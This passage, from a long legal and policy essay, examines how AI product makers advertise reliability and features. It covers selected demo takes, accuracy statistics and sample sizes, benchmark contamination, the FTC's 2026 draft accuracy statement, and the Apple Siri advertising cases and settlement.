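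Viewers can learn almost nothing about reliability from a successful take chosen in this way. A product that works 95 percent of the time and the product that works 40 percent of the time would both almost certainly produce a clean take within six attempts. The problem gets worse when a video combines several tasks. If a company films the 40 percent product doing five tasks and allows six takes for each, it has about a 79 percent chance of getting all five right. A user who tries the same five tasks once each has about a 1 percent chance.

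A selected take is most like a customer testimonial. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, if an ad features a customer's results with a central part of the product, the agency assumes viewers will expect similar results. The advertiser needs evidence that those results are typical, or must clearly disclose what buyers can generally expect. Adding "results not typical" is usually not enough. *Colgate-Palmolive* does not clearly cover selected takes, because viewers really are watching the product do the task. Apple's Siri video is also different, because it showed a feature that buyers could not yet use.

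If a customer says in an ad that an assistant sorted her receipts in ten minutes, the company needs evidence about other customers. The FTC's Endorsement Guides don't directly apply if the company instead films its own employee using the assistant to sort receipts, because the employee is demonstrating the product, not endorsing it. But viewers would probably take the same message from both ads, and the FTC could challenge the demonstration under its general test for deception.

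Showing only an AI product's successful attempts is harder to justify than filming a car on an empty road, even if, as advertisers could argue, everyone expects a commercial to show a product at its best. A driver can find an empty road by getting up early, but the user of an AI product cannot choose the successful attempt in advance. For some tasks, the user can select the best result afterward, as the advertiser did. Someone making a birthday card can ask for six pictures and keep the best one, so a selected picture is a fairly honest demonstration of an image generator. Selection does not help when the user cannot recognize a wrong answer, as with advice on a lease, or cannot undo a mistake, such as a payment to the wrong person. For those tasks, the company should record every attempt and base its claim on the share that succeeded.

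## Stating how reliable a general-purpose assistant is

A company that records every attempt in its own test learns how often its assistant succeeded in that test. Buyers want to know how often it will succeed for them, and that rate can be very different.

### Does variable output defeat the doctrine?

An advertiser could argue that deception law doesn't fit a product whose answers vary, because one failure doesn't prove that the claim "it can check a lease" is false. And no test can predict which answer a buyer will get tomorrow.

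Sellers of drugs, tires and batteries have the same difficulty and still advertise lawfully, because they state a rate or an average and the conditions behind it. Under the federal grading system for tires, for instance, test tires run for 7,200 miles on a road course in Texas. A tire with a treadwear grade of 300 should last about three times as long on that course as one graded 100. A driver can use the grade to choose between two sets of tires, though not to predict when her own will wear out. The maker of an assistant could likewise state how often the assistant succeeds without promising that any single answer is right.

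The advertiser's better reply is that tires, drugs and phone batteries each do a defined job. Tires roll on roads, and a drug company may generally promote a drug only for the conditions that regulators have approved. Phone makers usually state battery life for a named activity, such as playing video, because a game would drain the battery faster. A general-purpose assistant has no defined job, since one user may ask it to tidy up emails while another asks about inheritance tax.

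Differences in what people ask for are a bigger problem than randomness, because removing the randomness would still leave the company without a single accuracy figure to advertise. Suppose an assistant always gives the same answer to the same request, and handles 98 percent of email requests and 60 percent of tax questions correctly. Someone whose requests are 90 percent email and 10 percent tax gets a correct result 94.2 percent of the time (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60). Someone with the opposite mix gets one 63.8 percent of the time.

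Suppose instead that the output is random but the job is fixed. A program reads the total from a receipt and gets any given receipt right 95 percent of the time. The company can advertise "95 percent", and a shopkeeper with a thousand receipts will get about 50 errors. Randomness can even help her, because if the errors are independent, running each receipt three times and taking the majority answer raises the accuracy to about 99 percent. Rerunning the program wouldn't help if it always failed on the same 5 percent of receipts.

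The missing task mix is therefore the main problem, since ordinary statistics can handle the randomness. Averaging over all users doesn't solve it. If 80 percent of users have the email-heavy mix and 20 percent the tax-heavy one, and all of them ask equally often, the average accuracy is about 88 percent. That figure is true but matches neither group's accuracy, and it could badly mislead the fifth of the audience with the tax-heavy mix. An advertiser is liable for misleading a significant minority.

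Carmakers have a similar problem, because fuel use depends on how much of a person's driving is in town. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculates its combined mileage figure by assuming 55 percent city driving and 45 percent highway driving, and the label on a new car also shows the city and highway figures separately. Makers of assistants could likewise publish a reliability rate for each common kind of task, along with an average for a stated mix of tasks, which they could base on the records they already have of what people ask.

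Separate accuracy figures for easy and hard questions, modeled on city and highway mileage ratings, would be imperfect. Drivers know when they are on a highway, but people often can't tell whether their tax question is easy or hard. The advertisement may also change which questions people ask. A user who reads that an assistant is 94 percent accurate may start giving it questions she would previously have taken to an accountant, and then the 94 percent figure no longer applies to her.

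### How many tests a number needs

Suppose the company picks one kind of task and the assistant succeeds in 190 of 200 tests. The observed rate is 95 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 91 to 97 percent, because a different 200 tasks might have been easier or harder. The company can fairly say "correct in 95 percent of our tests", but not "at least 95 percent accurate", since the true rate could easily be 92 percent. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point on either side would take about 1,800 tests.

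This calculation assumes 200 separate tasks. If the company ran 20 tasks ten times each, and the assistant always passed 19 of them and always failed the other, the total would still be 190 successes in 200. But the company would have learned about only 20 tasks, and the interval would widen to about 76 to 99 percent. Repeating a task shows how much the assistant's answers vary, but measuring how widely its ability extends requires new tasks. A reviewer who sees "200 tests" in a company's file should ask how many different tasks there were.

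Autonomy claims need a separate calculation because an agent working alone has to complete many steps. If a job has ten steps, each succeeds 95 percent of the time, failures are independent, and any failure spoils the result, the agent will finish about 60 percent of jobs (0.95 to the tenth power). To finish 95 percent, it would need to get each step right about 99.5 percent of the time. But agents can notice and repair their own mistakes, and an agent with 95 percent success per step that repaired half its mistakes would finish about 78 percent of jobs. Because the repair rate is uncertain, step-by-step scores are poor evidence for a claim like "books your whole trip", and the company would do better to count how many trips the agent books completely.

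Claims about very rare errors need the most evidence. If a company checks n cases and finds no severe error, it can be 95 percent confident only that the severe-error rate is below about 3/n. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p, which generalizes the calculation for the fall-detecting camera. To support a claim of "fewer than 1 in 100,000", the company therefore needs about 300,000 cases with no severe error, or about 474,000 if it finds one.

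### The Pieces settlement

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton challenged this kind of claim in September 2024. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records and drafts notes for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, a hallucination being a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. Paxton alleged that this figure and similar ones were probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces settled without admitting a violation and paid no penalty. For five years, when it advertises such a measure, it must either explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor assess the product and keep its claims consistent with the auditor's findings.

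The settlement did not establish the true rate, so it does not show that the claim was false. But the claim would be hard to support. If a nurse needs two minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 summaries takes 10,000 hours, or about five people working for a year. If the nurses miss half of the severe errors, they would need to check twice as many summaries. Using a second AI model to pick out suspicious summaries for people to check would be much cheaper, but the company would then have to test how many severe errors that model misses.

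The duty to define the measure is probably the most valuable part of the settlement, because the same test can produce very different figures. One reviewer may count a wrong date for a past operation as severe while another calls it trivial. The figure also depends on whether the company counts errors per statement or per summary. If a summary contains 50 statements, one severe error in 100,000 statements is one in 2,000 summaries. A hospital that writes 400 summaries a day would then see a severe error about every five days. If the rate were one in 100,000 summaries, it would see one about every eight months.

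Pieces' software did a fairly well-defined job, an advantage the maker of a general-purpose assistant doesn't have. A rate for "severe hallucinations" in an assistant that also discusses recipes and court deadlines would raise all of these problems and the task-mix problem.

### What "up to" tells buyers

Advertisers often deal with variable results by stating the best one, as in "up to 98 percent accurate". The FTC has evidence that many people don't read "up to" literally, as a maximum. In a study it published in 2012, the marketing researchers Manoj Hastak and Dennis Murphy showed people an advertisement for replacement windows that promised savings of either "up to 47%" or simply 47 percent on heating and cooling bills. Many people who saw the "up to" version thought that nearly all buyers would save 47 percent, and leaving out "up to" made little difference to how many believed this.

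In the same year the FTC settled with five window sellers. The orders allowed them to make an "up to" claim about savings only if they could show that all or almost all buyers were likely to get the maximum. The orders bind only those five companies, so another advertiser could argue for a looser test. The study tested one window advertisement, which does not prove how people read claims about software. People may know from experience, for example, that internet speeds sold as "up to" some figure usually fall short. Still, the study is a good reason for the maker of an assistant to run its own survey before relying on the phrase.

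For the assistant that handles email well and tax badly, "up to 98 percent" would be accurate only for buyers who never ask about tax. Under the standard in the window orders, the company could make that claim only if nearly all buyers never asked about tax. "From 60 to 98 percent, depending on the task" would also give buyers the low end, which matters more when they are deciding whether to check an answer.

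### Benchmark scores as evidence

Companies that have no figures for everyday use often advertise a benchmark score, which is a model's result on a fixed set of problems. A score can support the narrow claim that one version of the model, with certain tools and a certain number of attempts, solved a certain share of those problems. It can also support a comparison with a rival tested on the same problems under the same conditions. A buyer who sees the score next to a claim about household tasks is likely to infer more than that.

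A model may have already seen a benchmark's questions and answers, because language models learn from enormous amounts of public text. Researchers call this contamination. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang, Spandan Garg and Roshanak Zilouchian Moghaddam looked for contamination in a well-known benchmark built from real faults in public software projects. They gave models only the written description of a fault, not the code, and asked which file contained it. The best accuracy was 76 percent for faults in the benchmark and 53 percent for faults in projects outside it. The gap suggests models partly remember the benchmark's projects, although some of it could arise because those projects' file names are easier to guess. A company with a contaminated score has evidence of how its model performs on familiar problems, but a customer's problem is usually unfamiliar.

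The company may also have tested a different version from the one it supplies. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high position on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The version that earned this position was one that Meta had tuned for conversation and labeled "experimental". The version offered to developers as a download ranked far lower when it was later listed. Despite the label, a reader would naturally assume that a score in a product announcement belongs to that product.

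*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 versions each have a true success rate of 95 percent, and the company runs each one on a separate set of 200 tests. There is about an even chance that the best of them scores 98 percent or more. Publishing that score would be honest only in the sense that the test took place, so the company should retest the chosen version on new problems before advertising the figure.

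Extra attempts have a similar effect. Some tests let a model try a problem several times and count it as solved if any attempt works. A model that solves each problem 60 percent of the time would score more than 99.9 percent with eight attempts. That score may fairly represent what a customer gets in programming, where software can automatically check which attempt works, but someone who asks once whether a rash needs a doctor gets the 60 percent success rate. Tests that use special tools or far more computing time than the ordinary product cause the same mismatch, and an advertiser who quotes such a score should at least describe the test setup.

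Even a clean score for the right version may be a poor guide to ordinary use, because users make mistakes of their own. Andrew Bean and colleagues measured this in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026) by giving 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asking them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone from the full descriptions, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they normally would.

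Bean and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and draw out what a user forgot to mention. The participants were imagining an illness, so they could not notice a symptom that the description left out. But weak models don't explain the finding, since the models did very well when tested alone. An advertiser could cite a score like the 95 percent to support a claim that an assistant "knows medicine", but would need a test with human users to support a claim that it helps people find out what is wrong with them.

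### The FTC's draft statement on accuracy

The draft policy that the FTC issued in July 2026 concerns what an assistant's maker was trying to achieve, whereas the calculations above concern how often the assistant succeeds. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to write the policy as part of a campaign against state AI laws. The draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), says that AI companies have told consumers, expressly and by implication, that their systems aim at "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". On this reasoning, a company that secretly designs its system to pursue something else breaks an implied promise.

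According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the marketing phrases that the FTC cites as evidence include Anthropic's description of its assistant Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The agency also cites a news column's claim, based on Anthropic's research, that more than 90 percent of users do no further fact-checking.

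Zweifel-Keegan's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* quotes a passage in which the FTC accepts that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance, or may ask for something untrue as entertainment. The agency objects to companies steering a model's answers toward another aim without disclosing it. Its main example is a developer who trains a model to override correct facts to make up for "historical injustices" while advertising the model as accurate. The FTC's draft would apply even if the company meant well or was complying with a state law such as Colorado's, because motive is no defense to deception. The company could avoid liability by telling users plainly about the other aim.

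Most commenters criticized the draft, but some also supported parts of it. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that hidden objectives can harm people who rely on AI for important decisions, and that motive is irrelevant. ICLE, a law and economics research center, welcomes the call for a single national framework and agrees that the FTC Act covers AI companies. Both want the FTC to revise the draft substantially.

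Sayyed's main objection is that the FTC assumed the implied promise without establishing it. The promise is not clear from the advertisements, so under the 1983 statement the agency would need outside evidence of how buyers read them. Instead it combined slogans from several companies, among them "Like an expert in your pocket", into one promise for the whole industry. Sayyed regards much of this language as puffery. He adds that the 90 percent figure shows at most that people rely on the answers, and people might rely just as much on a system they expect to weigh accuracy against safety and tone. ICLE notes that the large providers' terms warn users that outputs may be wrong, which makes a promise of accuracy harder to infer.

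This criticism is convincing about how broad the promise is, but less convincing about whether a promise exists. Selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, and an assistant that answers questions is supposed to try to answer them well. Most buyers would believe that without a slogan. The warnings don't contradict it, since an honest adviser can try hard and still be wrong. The FTC has not shown which other aims buyers would object to. A survey could describe several, such as avoiding offense, refusing dangerous requests or favoring an advertiser's products, and ask people which ones they already expect.

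The draft is also selective. It exempts safeguards for cybersecurity and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment doesn't protect, while its examples of improper steering mostly concern equity and left-wing ideology. Sayyed points out that a user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal has, formally, also been steered away from her goal. The FTC could answer that people expect such refusals, and they probably do, but then it should apply the same test to every other aim. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, argue that the agency should keep to claims about verifiable product performance and has no authority to judge whether "ideological" speech is accurate. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with attorneys general from about 20 other jurisdictions, objects that models have no neutral state for developers to depart from, because every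 model reflects choices about its training. The attorneys general agree with the FTC, however, that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements and that the law can hold the companies to them.

Other critics doubt that accuracy means anything for a general-purpose assistant. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) contrasts such an assistant with software that classifies medical images. Each image has a correct classification, so anyone can count the software's errors. An assistant's individual statements can be true or false, but the three groups think it makes no more sense to call its behavior as a whole accurate than to call a search engine accurate. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) describes a question to which assistants gave different answers, none of them wrong. The firm asked three leading assistants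 to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but one chose Albert Einstein as the third and the other two chose Henry Ford.

This argument is a serious problem for the FTC's test, which, as ZwillGen describes it, depends on whether a company deliberately made its answers worse to serve some other aim. If no answer is best, it is hard to say which one is worse. The argument is much less helpful to a company that has advertised an accuracy figure, because claiming "95 percent accurate" implies that there are right answers and that the company counted them. If an open-ended product has no right answers to count, the company should not have published the figure. ZwillGen similarly recommends that the FTC keep asking what a company claims and whether it has the evidence.

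The Federal Register published the draft on 7 July 2026 and still listed it as a proposed statement at the end of August. Sayyed, ICLE and the attorneys general all reject the draft's theory that federal deception law overrides conflicting state AI laws, and courts have not tested it. Sayyed argues that a company can follow the state law and tell its users that it does, and ICLE knows of no relevant state law that makes it impossible to obey federal deception law as well.

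### What the treatment of hallucinations leaves of an accuracy claim

A footnote in the draft matters more for ordinary advertising than its main argument. In it, the FTC reasons that wrong outputs do not by themselves break the law because hallucinations come from technical and resource limits, not from a decision to work against the user. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that a company could still deceive consumers by misrepresenting how likely hallucinations are.

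An express claim therefore carries as much legal risk as before. If a company advertises that its assistant gets 98 percent of tax questions right and the true figure is 60 percent, the advertisement itself is deceptive, whatever caused the wrong answers. Sayyed, who would keep and expand the footnote, also says that ordinary deception analysis applies "without modification" to an express, falsifiable claim that lacks support. The FTC's case against Workado, which advertised its detector as 98 percent accurate, would come out the same way. Advertising that an assistant "rarely makes things up" would also be risky, because the phrase is a claim about likelihood even without a number, and a company that has never measured the rate has no basis for it.

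The footnote protects a company that says nothing specific about reliability. Even the promise that the FTC finds implied in the industry's marketing is only about effort. A company whose assistant gets 40 percent of tax questions wrong keeps that promise if it did the best that its technology and budget allowed. Buyers who took "like an expert in your pocket" to mean that they could rely on the answers would have to show that the advertisement as a whole made that stronger claim, for example because it showed the assistant working on a tax return.

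The line between a technical limit and a design decision is also less clear than the footnote suggests. ZwillGen says developers must decide when a model should guess and when it should decline to answer. OpenAI figures from September 2025 show how much this decision can matter. On a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer 52 percent. By accuracy alone, the older model is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

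The accompanying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), argues that common benchmarks encourage this guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". A company that wants a high score to advertise therefore has a reason to let its model guess. If it knowingly does so to the detriment of users who would prefer an honest refusal, the resulting errors come partly from a business aim it never disclosed to them. This looks rather like the undisclosed steering that the FTC condemns, though it has nothing to do with ideology. The Massachusetts Attorney General warns against a sweeping exemption for a related reason, which is that hallucinations may in time become avoidable and would then result from developers' choices.

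The FTC would probably have trouble bringing such a case today. Many users prefer a guess to a refusal, for example when trying to remember the name of a film, so a high guessing rate does not in itself betray the user. The agency would need internal documents showing that the company knew users wanted something else. The advertisement would be much easier to challenge. A company that promotes a score of 24 percent against a rival's 22 without saying how many answers were wrong may be omitting a material fact, since a buyer who plans to rely on the answers would want to know that.

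The footnote also does not protect a company from state attorneys general, who can act on their own, as Paxton did against Pieces. Other federal rules can make the error itself unlawful. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2023 that a bank may break the law if its chatbot gives customers wrong information where the law requires accuracy.

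## Advertising features that arrive or change by software update

A reliability figure describes one version of a product, and a company can replace that version overnight on devices people bought months ago. Under American advertising law, regulators judge a claim by what the product could do, and what evidence the advertiser had, when the company made the claim.

A web page has many such dates, because the company repeats the claim to every new visitor. Suppose a company truthfully advertises in March that its assistant books restaurant tables. An update breaks the function in June, and the company doesn't change the page until September. The company misled only the people who read the claim after the update. If the function had instead been missing in March and arrived in June, the company would have misled those who read the claim before the update.

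Statements about the future are harder to judge. The claim "will book tables from the autumn" is neither true nor false in March, but a reasonable buyer would take it to mean that the company has good grounds to expect the function by then. Those grounds could be a working prototype and a realistic schedule, but not a hope that engineers will solve an unsolved problem. If a well-founded schedule slips, the original statement was still lawful, but the company has to correct the page once it learns of the delay. Even if accepted, Tesla's argument that "capability" referred to later updates would only have made its claim a statement about the future.

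The FTC dealt with advertising for missing functions long before phones had AI. In the 1990s it settled with Apple, which had advertised certain Macintosh computers as upgradable to the newer PowerPC processor before the upgrade was available. In 2001 it settled with Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard over advertisements suggesting that their handheld computers gave access to the internet and email anywhere. Buyers needed a separate modem, which the companies mentioned only in small print. The FTC settled with Palm over similar claims in 2002. The handheld orders barred the companies from misrepresenting such functions and required them to tell buyers clearly about anything extra they had to buy. Handheld owners could buy a modem, but phone owners left without a promised software feature have to wait for the company to release it.

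### The Apple Intelligence campaign

On 10 June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its newer phones, tablets and computers. The most ambitious was a new version of Siri, its voice assistant. Apple said the new Siri would use the user's own messages and appointments ("personal context"), respond to what was on the screen, and carry out actions across several apps. In one commercial, the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of a man from a meeting at a café a couple of months earlier, and Siri supplies it.

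Lawyers for buyers who later sued say Apple repeated the message in keynote presentations, press releases and viral videos (Clarkson, Danitz and King, 2026, *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*). They also cite a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective iPhone buyers were more interested in the upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature. The iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024 without the upgraded Siri.

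Apple put the heading "Available Now" at the top of its Apple Intelligence web page, above descriptions of individual features. These included a tool that picks out important notifications, three image generators and a connection to ChatGPT, which Apple released in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025), NAD concluded that the heading implied buyers would have every listed feature when the phones launched. Apple lacked proper support for that claim when it first made it. Its footnotes did not help, because they were neither conspicuous nor close to the heading.

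Those features had arrived by the time NAD announced its decision on 22 April 2025, but NAD judged the claims as of the day Apple first made them. Apple said it disagreed with the findings about features that users now had, but would follow the recommendations. Apple's objection has some merit, because the ruling changed little for anyone who read the page that April. But people who had bought a phone in September had waited up to six months for features that Apple had advertised as available.

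The new Siri functions appeared under the same heading. According to Fortune (2026), Apple delayed them in March 2025 and pulled the advertisements, which had been running for several months. Apple told NAD that it had updated its promotional materials to make the features' status clear, and it permanently withdrew its "More Personal Siri" demonstration video. NAD therefore did not review the Siri claims, and its announcement did not say whether the updates were adequate. When NAD checks Apple's compliance, it will treat the claims as though it had recommended dropping them.

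### Landsheft v. Apple

Peter Landsheft sued Apple in a federal court in California on 19 March 2025. Seven similar suits followed, and in July the buyers filed a combined complaint of more than 200 pages, with 69 named plaintiffs and claims under the consumer laws of nearly every state. They said they would have paid much less for their phones, or not bought them, if they had known the new Siri was unavailable.

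Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had said from the outset that the features would arrive over time. A buyer who reads this learns that something will be missing on the first day, but not that the missing features are the ones in the commercial or that the wait will last almost two years. A buyer who sees the Siri functions listed under "Available Now" has good reason to think they are already available.

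Apple also argued that having delivered more than 20 other Apple Intelligence features cast doubt on whether the Siri claims were material. But that doesn't show that buyers cared little about the features it hadn't delivered. When it settled, Apple described the dispute as one about "two additional features". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that buyers' intense interest in those features had surprised the company, which suggests that they were quite important to people choosing a phone.

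Apple had a better argument that buyers needed to show they relied on the advertising. People replace phones for many reasons, such as a cracked screen or a better camera, and some never saw a Siri commercial. The Morgan Stanley survey doesn't prove reliance, because even the most popular AI feature can affect few purchases. In October 2026 the appeals court broke up the Tesla class over a similar problem. Apple advertised far more widely than Tesla, so more of its buyers must have seen the claim, but they saw it in many different forms.

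The court never decided whether Apple's buyers could sue as a group, because the company agreed to class treatment only for the settlement. The two sides reached an outline agreement in December 2025, after two days of mediation, and signed the final version on 5 May 2026. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Apple pays $250 million and denies all wrongdoing. The class is US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025.

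Judge Noël Wise gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026, stating in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that this is not a finding on the merits. Five of the named plaintiffs had opposed the settlement because it treats buyers with very different claims alike. Wise disagreed, reasoning that the Siri features have the same value on every eligible phone. The objectors still had a point, because a person who bought in June 2024 waited about nine months longer than one who bought in late March 2025, when the delay was already public. But sorting millions of people by purchase date might cost more than it is worth when the payments are this small.

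Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to file a claim (Lake, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, 2026). Wise will hold the final approval hearing on 24 February 2027, and no one will be paid before then (MacRumors, *Siri AI Settlement*, 2026). If Wise rejects the settlement, both sides will return to their earlier positions. The buyers would then have to seek class certification, and the Tesla ruling would weigh against them.

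### Putting a price on a missing feature

Since the phones worked, the buyers asked for the price premium rather than the full price. The premium is the extra amount they paid because of the Siri claims. It does not appear on a receipt, because Apple never sold the same phone without the claims.

The buyers' survey expert, Steven Gaskin, therefore estimated it with a choice-based conjoint analysis, a survey in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in price and features. The researcher uses those choices to work out how much of the price each feature accounts for. Gaskin concluded that changing "Includes Basic Siri" to "Includes an AI Enhanced Siri" added 5.5 percent to the price of an iPhone.

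The economist Colin Weir applied this percentage to Apple's sales records. The average phone in the class cost about $1,110, so the premium was about $61 a phone (0.055 × 1,110), or about $2.26 billion for all 37,078,131 phones. The settlement is about 11 percent of that total, or $6.74 a phone if divided equally among all the phones in the class.

Apple could have challenged Gaskin's 5.5 percent figure by pointing out that it charged $799 for the basic iPhone 16, the same as for the iPhone 15 a year earlier, which doesn't look like a surcharge for AI. The buyers could answer that, without the Siri campaign, Apple might have had to charge less or would have sold fewer phones at that price. A more serious weakness is that Gaskin compared a phone that has the new Siri with one that never gets it. Buyers received a phone that got it late, and the survey did not measure the value of a late feature.

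Claimants will probably receive much more than $6.74, because most owners don't file claims. About $174 million remains after the maximum lawyers' fees of $70 million and the other expected costs. The agreement sets a standard payment of $25 a phone, which rises to as much as $95 if few people claim and falls if many do. Lake reports that the lawyers told the court in November 2026 that claimants would likely get the full $61.06 premium, "if not more". The remaining money can cover that amount for at most about 2.8 million phones, or 8 percent of the total. The settlement could therefore fully compensate claimants, by the buyers' own estimate, while the owners of more than 90 percent of the phones get nothing.

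### Whether late delivery cures the deception

Apple's most far-reaching defense was that any damages would disappear once it delivered the features. According to the settlement agreement, Apple expected to add more Siri features in later updates at no extra cost.

This argument has some support in *Waller v. Hewlett-Packard*, a 2013 decision by another federal court in California about a backup drive. Hewlett-Packard had released a software update that addressed the alleged shortcoming. The judge refused to let buyers sue as a class, reasoning that with the update they "now have just what they paid for", as Clarkson, Danitz and King quote the decision. The judge was deciding whether the buyers could sue together, not whether the advertising was truthful when they bought the drive. The case therefore supports a limit on who can recover money more than a general rule that an update makes an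 old advertisement lawful.

No court ruled on the argument in Apple's case. The parties finished their written arguments on dismissal on 3 December 2025 and told the judge 15 days later that they had an outline settlement. The features still had not arrived by then, so a judge could only have considered a promise to deliver them. Loeb & Loeb advises companies that ship AI features after launch to assume they remain exposed for the time between the advertisement and the update.

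On 14 September 2026, Apple (2026) announced that the new Siri, "Siri AI", was starting to roll out to the public, 27 months after the first announcement and almost two years after the iPhone 16 went on sale. According to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026), Apple released it as a beta, or unfinished version, with personal context, awareness of the screen and actions in apps. Apple had advertised these functions in 2024. Users had to join a waitlist, as MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026) explains, and needed an iPhone 15 Pro or newer. Apple titled its announcement "Major updates for Apple's software platforms are now available", but the phrase just below, "start rolling out today", was more accurate for users on the waitlist.

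The defense is partly right. A buyer who still has her phone now has the feature, so paying her back the full premium would give her the feature for free. But she went without it for part of the phone's life. If she bought the phone in September 2024 and keeps it for four years, and the new Siri is equally useful throughout, she lost about half of the $61. A buyer who replaced the phone after two years lost all of it. Late delivery also can't restore the choice a buyer had in the shop, since she might have kept her old phone for another year had she known about the delay.

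A rule that delivery erases all damages would also encourage companies to advertise too early. A company could announce a feature two years ahead, use it to sell phones, and owe nothing if the feature eventually worked. Reducing the damages to match the length of the wait would avoid this without paying anyone twice.

Regulators have less reason to accept the defense, since the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. In South Korea, for example, Fair Trade Commission investigators have recommended penalties for Apple's advertising of nine Apple Intelligence features on its iPhone 16 website between September 2024 and March 2025, according to *Apple Korea faces potential $50 mil. fine over 'deceptive' iPhone AI ads* (Lee, 2026). Apple had advertised that Siri's personal context feature would arrive in Korean in early April 2025, but it arrived in October 2026. The investigators sent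 their report to the commission in November 2026, after the feature had arrived, and still recommended a fine, an order against similar conduct and a public disclosure.

The commission has not yet ruled, and Apple has six weeks from receiving the report to respond. The law allows a fine of up to 2 percent of related sales, which would be about 67 billion won, or $50 million. Relative to sales, the maximum fine would be more than three times the American settlement, which is about 0.6 percent of what buyers paid for the phones it covers, but the fine would not go to buyers.

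### When an update makes a feature worse

An update can also limit features that a company has already advertised. In November 2026, according to MacRumors, Apple began testing daily limits and paid upgrades for Siri AI and other features that run on its servers, in a trial version of its phone software. These features include Image Playground, an image generator that Apple had listed under "Available Now" in 2024. If Apple introduces the limits for everyone, their effect will depend on the free allowance, since far more people would notice a limit of three pictures a day than a limit of 100.

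New advertisements would have to mention a limit that ordinary users run into. People who bought their phones in 2024 would have a weaker case, because the feature did arrive and they would have to show that the old advertising implied unlimited free use for as long as they kept the phone. A company that shuts a product down completely takes a greater risk. In 2016, FTC staff investigated the home-device maker Nest for switching off the Revolv hub, which controlled lights and other appliances. They closed the investigation without action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was offering full refunds.

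A drop in quality is much harder to see than a shutdown or a daily limit. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, documented an early example by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of the language model GPT-4. The share of coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. Much of the drop occurred because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A person copying code from a chat window would hardly have noticed, but a program that ran the answers automatically would have failed most of the time.

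The example shows why a company has to retest the use it advertises, because a general test of programming skill might have found little difference between the versions. An advertiser that builds its product on another company's model also faces the risk that the supplier will change the model without asking. It can reduce this risk by paying for access to a fixed version, if the supplier offers one, and testing the next version before switching.

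Retesting takes more work than the first test may suggest. Suppose an assistant succeeded on 92 percent of tasks before an update, and the company wants to know whether the rate has fallen to 88 percent. It might accept an 80 percent chance of detecting such a fall (the test's power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If it gives each version its own random sample of tasks, it needs this many for each:

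n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.04² ≈ 880

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.04 is the fall the company wants to detect. With only 100 tasks per version, it would detect that fall about one time in six. To detect a one-point fall, from 92 to 91 percent, it would need about 12,200 tasks per version.

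A company usually needs fewer tasks if it gives both versions the same ones, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If the update breaks 6 percent of the tasks and fixes 2 percent, the net fall is again four points, but about 390 tasks run on both versions are enough to detect it. This method requires the company to have kept the old version, or at least its results.

A company that tests an update every month, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate per test, has about a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should repeat a worrying test before changing its advertising. It can also miss a slow decline if it compares each version only with the one before. If five updates each lowered the assistant's score by one percentage point, all five would probably pass, but the score would have dropped from 92 to 87 percent. The company should therefore also compare each new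 version with the figure it advertises.

The FTC has no rule on how often to retest. Under its factors for a reasonable basis, the maker of a recipe helper could probably release several updates without a new test, while the maker of a fall detector should test any update that affects detection before releasing it.

### Whether the old advertisement has to come down

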